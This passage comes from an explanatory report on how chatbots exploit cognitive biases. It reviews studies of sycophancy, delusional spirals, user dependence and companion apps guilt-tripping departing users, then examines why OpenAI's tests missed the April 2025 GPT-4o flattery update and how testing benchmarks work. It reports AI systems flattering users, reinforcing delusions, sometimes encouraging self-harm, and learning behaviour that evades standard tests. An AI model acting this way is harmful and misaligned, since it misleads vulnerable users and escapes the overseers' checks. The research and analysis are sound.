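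Satisfaction surveys can miss the influence. Participants in the book experiment rated their overall experience at 4.16 out of 5 whether the chatbot was neutral or openly persuasive, and they were about equally confident that their book suited them. Surveys do pick up some differences, as suggested by the lower helpfulness ratings for financial decisions in Sabour and colleagues' study. But a high score offers little reassurance, because most users of a manipulative agent call it helpful and people tend to like sycophantic answers.

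Labels may help a little. In the book experiment, the share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with labels, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, and the researchers recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the comparison group. Even a 15-point reduction would have left the share well above the neutral chatbot's 26.8%. The labels didn't make the chatbot less pushy, and it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

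Labels and warnings are even less useful against accidental influence, because no one can disclose an influence they don't know about. A furniture shop that labels its sponsored sofas may not know that the order of its prices makes customers spend more, so it can't warn them.

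## What harms have been measured and who could see them

Researchers have measured some harms from exploiting cognitive biases carefully and others hardly at all. The harms fall into five groups. People may spend money badly or choose a worse option. They may misjudge their own conduct, for example by deciding that a quarrel was entirely someone else's fault. They may form false beliefs. They may depend on an AI system at the expense of their relationships with other people. Finally, a shift too small to matter to any one user may add up across a population.

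The table shows what each party could learn from the information it normally has. For regulators, this excludes records they would have to demand from a company.

| Harm | User | Developer | Deployer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and choices | What she paid, but not what she would otherwise have bought | Test results, but no purchases | Sales, returns and A/B tests | Complaints |
| Judgement of her own conduct | Advice that seems fair | How often the model sides with users in tests | Good ratings and return visits | Published research |
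| False beliefs | Nothing, while she still holds the belief | Error rates on test questions | Chat logs | Lawsuits and press reports of severe cases |
| Dependence | Time spent, and perhaps distress when the system is unavailable | Little, if its tests are short | Use over months, but not loneliness offline | Surveys and lawsuits |
| Small shifts across many people | Nothing | Nothing, in tests of ordinary size | A difference between very large randomised groups | National trends with many possible causes |

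OpenAI both develops its models and runs ChatGPT, so it could combine the evidence in the two middle columns.

Most of the evidence on financial harm shows what people chose but not whether the choice left them worse off. For example, persuasive chatbots led more shoppers to pick a sponsored book, but those shoppers may have enjoyed it as much as any other. To measure a loss, researchers need a standard for judging which choice is better.

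### Judgement of one's own conduct

Someone who has quarrelled with her sister may ask a chatbot who was in the right. Confirmation bias makes her more likely to believe an answer that takes her side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots give such answers and how they affect people.

Researchers gave 11 models three sets of prompts: 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. An LLM judge labelled whether each answer endorsed what the user had done. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions for 51% of the Reddit posts and 47% of the statements about harmful or dishonest acts.

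The paper's best-known figure, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a gap in percentage points. People endorsed the user in 39% of their answers to the advice requests, so a rate 1.49 times as high would put the models at 58%. Counts in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title show that the models' rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. The 49 is probably an average of the gaps for the three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47 points). If so, it is a poor summary, because the Reddit posts were selected so that the human rate was zero, and the preprint lists no human answers to the harmful statements.

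These rates also leave out answers that took no explicit side, which made up 57–86% of the models' answers to the advice requests, depending on the model, and 68% of the human ones. Across all answers, the models explicitly endorsed the user about 25% of the time and people did so about 12% of the time. The models' rate is still about twice as high, but the gap shrinks to 13 points.

Cheng and colleagues measured the effects in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dilemma, such as a man whose news of his wife's pregnancy upset a relative who had just miscarried. They read an answer that either sided with that person or opposed them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the sycophantic answers changed people's views on seven-point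 scales, compared with the opposing answers.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, with a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Dilemmas, with a human or AI named as the source | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Participants' own conflicts | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after opposing answers, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones. Neither a warm style nor the named source significantly changed these effects. One possible explanation for the effects is that the sycophantic chatbot asked people to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies.

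Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. They were also more willing to ask it for advice again (13% more in two of the experiments). When they wrote about the live chat, they called the sycophantic chatbot objective or unbiased about as often as the opposing one (7% and 8%). A deployer would see satisfied users, and training on user approval would reward the sycophantic answers.

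The study's main weakness is that its live chats compared a sycophantic chatbot only with a highly critical one. The researchers instructed the first to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the second to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 did when given the same conversations, but few people would otherwise have consulted a chatbot as critical as the other one. The study had no group without a chatbot. It also had no neutral chatbot; the researchers had found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

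The participants' own conflicts were also ambiguous by design, and nobody else judged who was at fault, so some people who became more confident that they were right may have been right. The results on the Reddit dilemmas are better evidence of misjudgement, although the standard there is the opinion of other Reddit users.

### Advice that brought opposed people closer

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) covered a larger set of decisions and had a more favourable result. Each of the 1,510 US adults in the study was given ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, investing in a fund or sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for instance towards sending the stranger a little or a lot. They then either decided straight away or first chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

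The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The figure was 77% for the more sycophantic version. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected such advice to drive users with opposing leanings further apart.

The outcome was the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned high and people who had leaned low. Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. After using the ordinary chatbot, people who had leaned high chose 0.11 lower and people who had leaned low chose 0.10 higher, so the gap narrowed by about 0.22, or a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it by only 0.03, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

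Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learned something from the chatbot and discounted its flattery. A user who knows that a chatbot praises nearly every plan learns little from its praise but a lot from an objection. This would explain why the gap narrowed less when the chatbot was more sycophantic than usual and among people who rarely used AI.

A narrower gap doesn't always mean better decisions, because a chatbot that anchored everyone on the same wrong number would also narrow it. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, so its advice was useful on average. But most of the tasks had no correct answer, and on those we can't use the experiment to tell good advice from a shared bias.

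### Where the two studies conflict

Both teams found that more sycophantic advice leaves people closer to the view they started with. Their findings differ mainly because Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann also included a group with no chatbot.

In the live chats about real conflicts, people rated how right they were at about 5.2 after talking to the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 after talking to the critical one. The study had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell how much each chatbot contributed to the difference. Each moved people by half a point if they would have answered 4.7 without a chat, but the sycophantic chatbot had no effect if they would have answered 5.2.

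The decisions also differ, because a chatbot can contribute facts to a tax calculation but gets only one person's account of a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but their moral tasks included dividing $3 with a stranger, which has little in common with apologising to a sister. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is at stake. Their conclusion that current AI advice tends to improve judgement is therefore reasonable for many economic decisions, but they don't have the data to extend it to personal conflicts.

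The teams disagree more directly about what users want. Cheng and colleagues argue that people's preference for sycophancy gives companies little reason to reduce it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that difference was not significant at the usual level. Both results could be true if people like agreement up to roughly the level chatbots already provide. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no upward trend in average sycophancy since 2024.

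That level may be higher in personal conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people chose among several response styles. A majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better.

### False beliefs and delusions

Chatbots with a hidden aim can shift people's beliefs, but there is less evidence that ordinary chatbots mislead people. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Batista and Griffiths in which AI use may have strengthened confirmation bias in a classic reasoning task. They also cite Rathje and colleagues, who found that standard models had no effect on attitudes to four polarised political issues.

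The most serious reports concern delusions, which are beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, according to them or their families. Many came from a support group. Some believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel or brought an AI to consciousness, and one died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

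A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and claims or hints of sentience in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of messages. Conversations continued more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

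These percentages describe messages within 19 extreme cases, so they don't measure how common such cases are. The researchers looked for people who had suffered harm and excluded chat logs without signs of delusion. To calculate a rate, they would also need to know how many people used the same chatbots without harm.

For a similar reason, the logs can't establish a cause. They show how often chatbots were sycophantic to users who became deluded, but not what share of users with sycophantic chatbots become deluded. If chatbots are equally sycophantic to everyone, finding a lot of sycophancy in these logs isn't evidence that it causes delusions. A user who is already losing touch with reality may also bring up romance or sentience and keep talking longer, whatever the chatbot replies. The logs contained no official diagnoses and often didn't cover a person's full history with chatbots.

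Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised data on both confirmed and borderline cases. A deployer also has the conversations of people who weren't harmed, so it could compare harmed and unharmed users. But it would need people to check any labels assigned by a language model. When two of the researchers reviewed 133 messages that the language model had labelled as expressing violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82.

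A deluded user may be the last to recognise the harm, so relatives can be better placed to notice it. Officials can also learn of severe cases without company data. Moore and colleagues note that 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025 to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional outputs.

### Dependence

Dependence develops over weeks or months, so a single conversation can't show it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

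People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. This was the trial's most worrying result, but the researchers hadn't randomised the amount of use, so chatting may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report, the questions the researchers registered in advance compared voices and topics.

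The randomised comparisons found small and mixed effects. People who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjustment for time spent. That adjustment makes the comparison less reliable, because the voices themselves led people to spend more time. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who had open-ended ones.

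Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, barely more than the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

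In a later experiment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought or avoided a relationship with users. They randomly assigned people to different versions for a month. The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood in the moment by about 2.5 percentage points, but the benefit faded with repeated use. Attachment persisted, and loneliness, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing did not improve. A survey of mood after a first conversation would have detected the initial benefit but not its fading or the lasting attachment.

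Sycophancy may make human company less appealing by comparison. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people who talked to a sycophantic AI for three weeks were then nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world interactions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users over time, reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower wellbeing through less contact with people. This finding doesn't rule out that people had begun to withdraw for other reasons.

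Companions can also help. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned person helped more than texting with an AI. Whether a companion does harm therefore depends partly on whether it replaces time with other people or time alone.

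Some companion apps make it harder for users to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user and say goodbye after four exchanges. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the increase.

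The 37% applies only to conversations in which the user said goodbye, and many people leave without doing so. In the three chat datasets that De Freitas and colleagues examined, users said goodbye in 12–23% of conversations. If users of the six apps said goodbye equally often, they would encounter such a tactic in about 4–9% of conversations. The audit also can't show whether anyone designed the tactics or whether the models learned them in training.

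Users can notice this harm more easily than most other harms. In the experiments, the tactics made participants feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. A deployer that measures only session length could miss this until users leave.

### Small shifts across many people

ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by 2026, according to figures cited by Conlon and Schwardmann. Suppose that 300 million people ask a chatbot whether to take out a loan, and that half would have borrowed anyway. If the chatbot's advice raises that share to 50.1%, it changes the decision of one person in 1,000, and no user could detect the effect. Across 300 million people, though, that adds 300,000 loans. If each leaves the borrower $200 worse off, the total loss is $60 million.

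Most researchers couldn't detect the effect either. When about half of people choose each option, an experiment needs roughly 3.92/*δ*² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *δ*. For a difference of 0.1 percentage points (*δ* = 0.001), that is 3.9 million people per group. With 1,200 per group, about as many as in Cheng and colleagues' three experiments combined, researchers could reliably detect only differences of 5.7 percentage points or more. A large deployer could run the larger experiment on its own users.

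A small shift in the average can have a larger proportional effect at the extremes. If loneliness scores follow a normal distribution, 0.135% of people score more than three standard deviations above the average. Raising everyone's score by 0.02 standard deviations would put 0.144% of people above that same threshold. Among 300 million people, about 27,000 more would be severely lonely by this definition, an increase of 7%.

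These sums assume that the effect is real and that researchers measured it accurately. An experiment with 1,200 people per group has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, or 12 million people out of 300 million. The sums also assume that participants resemble ordinary users, that the effect lasts, and that people would otherwise have decided without advice. Some would have asked a friend or a lender, who might have influenced them more.

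Totals can also hide who is harmed. Sycophantic advice might encourage some people to take bad loans and others to turn down good ones, leaving the number of loans unchanged. An average shift of 0.1 points could mean that everyone is slightly more likely to borrow, or that 2% of users are 5 points more likely to and the rest are unaffected. In the second case, the harm is large enough to matter to those users, and a deployer would have to look within that group to find it.

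Benefits add up in the same way. If ordinary chatbot advice makes people slightly more accurate, as it did on Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks that had correct answers, the gain across 300 million users could exceed the loss from the extra loans.

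## Why developers and deployers miss the effect

Even OpenAI, which has the evidence available to both developers and deployers, missed a serious case of sycophancy in April 2025. It released a GPT-4o update to all ChatGPT users, and the updated model flattered them so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. None of OpenAI's tests had led it to stop the release, and the results of its test on real users had favoured the update.

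### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of users, and a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

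OpenAI called this an early assessment. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that internal teams particularly blamed training that gave too much weight to conversations users liked.

Engineers had produced many versions of the update, kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. So the company selected for users' approval both in training and when choosing between the trained versions.

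| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked the model |
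| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | – | Not part of the launch process |

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

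### Why OpenAI overruled its testers

Accounts differ on how clear the internal warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the employees are right, the people making the decision could have had a more specific warning than OpenAI implied in its post.

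Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, estimates that OpenAI's checks produce hundreds of signals before a release. It adds that strange models are common during development and that it is often hard to identify what is wrong with one. Someone who wants to delay a launch because a model feels odd is therefore asking colleagues to set aside many good results without a measurement to support the concern.

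The testers also had no formal power to stop the launch over their doubts. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but its process for reviewing a model's general behaviour was looser. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test for it that an update had to pass. By contrast, Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

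Commercial aims also favored the update, HH. By April 2025, daily or weekly return rates had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team, and HH improved them. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

OpenAI could have seen before the launch that its A/B test was a poor reason to dismiss testers' doubts about the model's tone. Training had rewarded the model for getting thumbs-up clicks, and the test then counted thumbs-up clicks, so a good result was likely whether the model had become more helpful or just more flattering. It would still be unreasonable to let every tester's vague unease stop a launch, and outsiders can't judge how much weight it deserved here because OpenAI has not said how often such unease turns out to be justified.

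### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle ones.

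The rollback was only a partial fix because it restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had that fault. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better than its predecessor at maths, science and coding.

GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was a more thorough attempt to reduce sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, versus 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

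The figures from real conversations are more convincing than the test results, because a model trained to lower its sycophancy score should do well on a similar test. But they still depend on how OpenAI defines sycophancy. A model could learn to drop obvious praise while leaving out facts the user would rather not hear.

Independent tests support the claim of improvement but suggest that much of the problem remained. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT and graded the replies. GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, including flattery and reinforcement of delusions. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per reply, but a strong instance counted as up to three, so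 the share of replies containing any flattery could be considerably lower.

Some later evidence covers only the start of a conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in sycophancy across 102 models, but they compared only replies to opening messages. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of eight recent models including GPT-6 Astra, 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the first reply. That share is high partly because most replies in a long conversation come after the first. Even so, a model could become more sycophantic in long conversations without affecting the 102-model comparison.

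OpenAI has also widened its tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that an October 2025 update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of emotional reliance among users under 18, on which the new model did better than its predecessor. OpenAI warns that the test consists of difficult cases, so the scores don't indicate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

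The commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals". GPT-4o stayed available until February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it.

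OpenAI's defence is that people come back to a useful product, which is often true, but they also come back to a flattering one.

### Success measures, late harms and missing comparisons

Most software faults make some recorded number worse. When an update breaks a furniture shop's payment page, for example, sales fall and someone investigates. But an update that exploits a bias may improve the number the company watches. The shop's revenue rises when an expensive sofa anchors customers' sense of a reasonable price, and ChatGPT's approval ratings rose when it flattered people. Staff have little reason to investigate an improvement, and the next round of training or testing may reinforce the effect.

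The harm also tends to appear after the test has ended. A user can click thumbs-up within seconds of reading that her business plan is brilliant, but may not lose her savings on it until a year later. OpenAI monitored the April update for two days after its release, long enough to notice a wave of complaints but not a change in how people lived. Keeping a comparison group on the old version for months could reveal slower effects.

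Without a comparison group, a company has no record of what its users would otherwise have done. The logs may show that a woman asked ChatGPT about leaving her job and then left it, but not whether she would have left anyway. During an A/B test, the users with the old version provide an estimate of this, but only on average and only for outcomes that the company records. Once OpenAI had given everyone HH, it could compare that week's users with the previous week's, but any difference would also reflect the news, the season and other changes.

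A company may also hold relevant evidence and not look at it. In March 2025, before HH existed, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Those cases don't prove that the chatbot caused the crises, but OpenAI could have found many such conversations earlier by searching its logs.

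### How averages hide small groups

Suppose a company's update makes some users more dependent on its chatbot by half a standard deviation, a substantial effect. A standard two-group test needs about 16/*d*² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. If the company knows which users are susceptible and tests only them, it needs about 16/0.5² = 64 people per group.

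If only 2% of users are susceptible and the company doesn't know which ones, the average effect across all users is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 standard deviations. The test then needs 16/0.01² = 160,000 people per group. If only 1% were susceptible, it would need 640,000, because halving the susceptible share quadruples the required sample.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so OpenAI could have found 320,000 people for a test. Measuring the right outcome would have been harder, because clicks don't measure dependence and a questionnaire reaches only people willing to answer. Even a statistically significant result might not have changed anyone's mind, since a difference of 0.01 standard deviations looks negligible to someone who doesn't know it comes from a few badly affected users.

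No sample would be large enough to reveal the harm in the average if slight benefits to the other 98% cancelled it out. The company can detect the harm much more easily if its data help to identify who is at risk. With 3,200 users per group, about 64 in each would be susceptible, and the company could compare these two subgroups directly. It would have to choose the characteristic that defines them in advance, though, because a search through hundreds of possible subgroups will turn up some large differences by chance. In the simulations where a chatbot learned to target 2% of users, standard tests missed the behaviour because they lacked the cues that set it off, so a developer also has to test the model with the kind of user who gives those cues.

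Severe harms may be even rarer. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update raised that figure by a tenth, to 0.077%, another 56,000 people would show such signs. Detecting the increase in an A/B test would take about 2.4 million people per group. OpenAI said that emotional dependence and distress are hard to measure partly because they are rare.

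### Building on another company's model

A furniture shop that builds its assistant on another company's model has less information than OpenAI had. It uses the model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's. The shop can see its own sales and returns, but not how the developer trained the model or what the latest update changed. If an update makes the assistant praise whichever sofa a customer mentions first, sales may rise and the shop may attribute the increase to its spring catalogue. The developer knows about the update but doesn't know that customers later regret their purchases.

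A deployer can't assume that its product will behave like the developer's own app, even if the model has the same name. Kirgis and colleagues ran the same scenarios through ChatGPT and the API versions that OpenAI's documentation presents as the models used in ChatGPT. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and suggested outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way. The exact ratios are uncertain because the study used only 14 conversations per version.

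The model can also change after a deployer has tested it. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API version with those of an August benchmark that used the same scenarios. In August, harmful behaviours were roughly ten times as common as helpful ones such as disagreeing with the user. By October, helpful behaviours were more common by a similar ratio. GPT-4o's results barely changed, so a difference in testing method is unlikely to explain the reversal. GPT-5 had improved, but a deployer that tested it only in August would have missed a change in either direction.

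In that case the version's name ended in "latest", so deployers could expect changes. Some choose a dated version to avoid this, but a dated version may change too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which a dated version of GPT-4o evaluated AI agents that adapt to feedback. The measured influence averaged 1.18 in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper reports checking that the procedure and the version were the same, and attributes the difference to a silent update. This is a single case, and a software fault can also produce exactly zero in every run.

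When a deployer notices a problem, the easiest remedy is to rewrite the system prompt, but this can replace one fault with another. In *FIGS*, a prompt telling models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models, so a deployer that tested only for sycophancy would have considered it a success. But in scenarios that called for measured validation of the user, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5% to 41.8%.

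Developers can also miss harms from products built on their models. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on an OpenAI model, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's researchers examined the app, and one of them found that the underlying model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance when asked about suicide and eating disorders. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Replika's popularity and its users' public distress had drawn attention to the problem, but a furniture shop's customers are unlikely to give a developer a similar warning.

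### Why OpenAI found the flattery so quickly

One could read the GPT-4o episode as a success. OpenAI decided to withdraw the update about three days after starting to release it, faster than most manufacturers recall a faulty product. If users catch mistakes this quickly, companies may not need to catch every one before release.

Users caught the flattery because it was unusually easy to see. It appeared within a single conversation and was absurd enough to mock in public. People could also compare the new replies with those they remembered from the week before. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, while the typical user in the A/B test had liked the model, so detection depended on a minority who disliked being flattered. Anchoring is harder to notice because a customer who pays too much as a result sees no strange reply to share.

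GG was also sycophantic, but less blatantly than HH. It drew no comparable outcry when it came out in late March, and a month later OpenAI chose it as the safe version to go back to. HH's quick withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of how long a milder fault can last. Other known cases are weak evidence too, because they exclude the faults that nobody has noticed.

Developers can take months to explain even a conspicuous habit in a model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. No evaluation had failed, but after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a check of its verbal habits showed that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT. The company didn't consider the level alarming and found the cause only after GPT-5.4 used the words even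 more. A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality had been favouring answers that mentioned such creatures.

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as it did elsewhere. The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, and GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

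OpenAI would probably have worked faster if the model's references to goblins had been dangerous. But it could search for the word "goblin", and its records showed which users had chosen the Nerdy personality. It wouldn't have these advantages with most biases. No single word identifies an answer that leaves out an unwelcome fact, and users don't choose a setting that shows they are easily swayed by flattery.

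## Testing a model for bias exploitation before release

OpenAI could count mentions of goblins because it knew which word to search for. No single word identifies bias exploitation, so a developer has to test how the model behaves or how it affects people. The cheapest method is to send the model a fixed set of prompts and have an LLM judge score the answers. Tests with simulated users cost more because each one is a whole conversation, and randomised experiments with people cost the most.

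### Fixed prompts scored by a language model

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea of dark patterns from web pages to chatbots. They tested for six kinds of behaviour: favouring the developer's own products, encouraging the user to treat the chatbot as a friend ("user retention"), sycophancy, posing as a person, changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it ("sneaking"), and producing harmful content. They wrote prompts meant to provoke these behaviours and had language models write more in the same style, for a total of 660. Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and LLM judges labelled every answer. A model's score is the share of its answers that show the behaviour.

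The average was 48%, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common behaviour (79%) and sycophancy the least (13%). All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. They also don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The 77% score for user retention, for example, came from prompts that invite the behaviour, such as one in which the user has had a terrible day, has nobody to talk to and asks the chatbot to be a friend.

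DarkBench leaves out preselected options and false scarcity, which it treats as features of interfaces more than of conversations. It also has no prompt that checks which price a shopping assistant mentions first.

Newer tests focus on sycophancy, and researchers often run several together, as in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) and *No Matter Who You Are* (2026). In one kind of test, researchers reply to a correct answer with an objection like "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" and count how often the model gives in. In another, they include the user's opinion on politics or philosophy in the prompt and count how often the model agrees. The ELEPHANT benchmark covers personal advice. Its judge checks whether an answer validates the user's feelings, avoids giving clear guidance, or accepts a mistaken view of the problem.

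A model that abandons a correct answer has clearly made a mistake. Agreement with an opinion is harder to interpret because the model might have given the same answer to anyone. To find out, a tester would have to repeat the question with the opposite opinion. Validating someone's feelings is often just kind, so ELEPHANT has the same judge score answers written by people as a baseline for the model's rate.

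### Checking the judge against people

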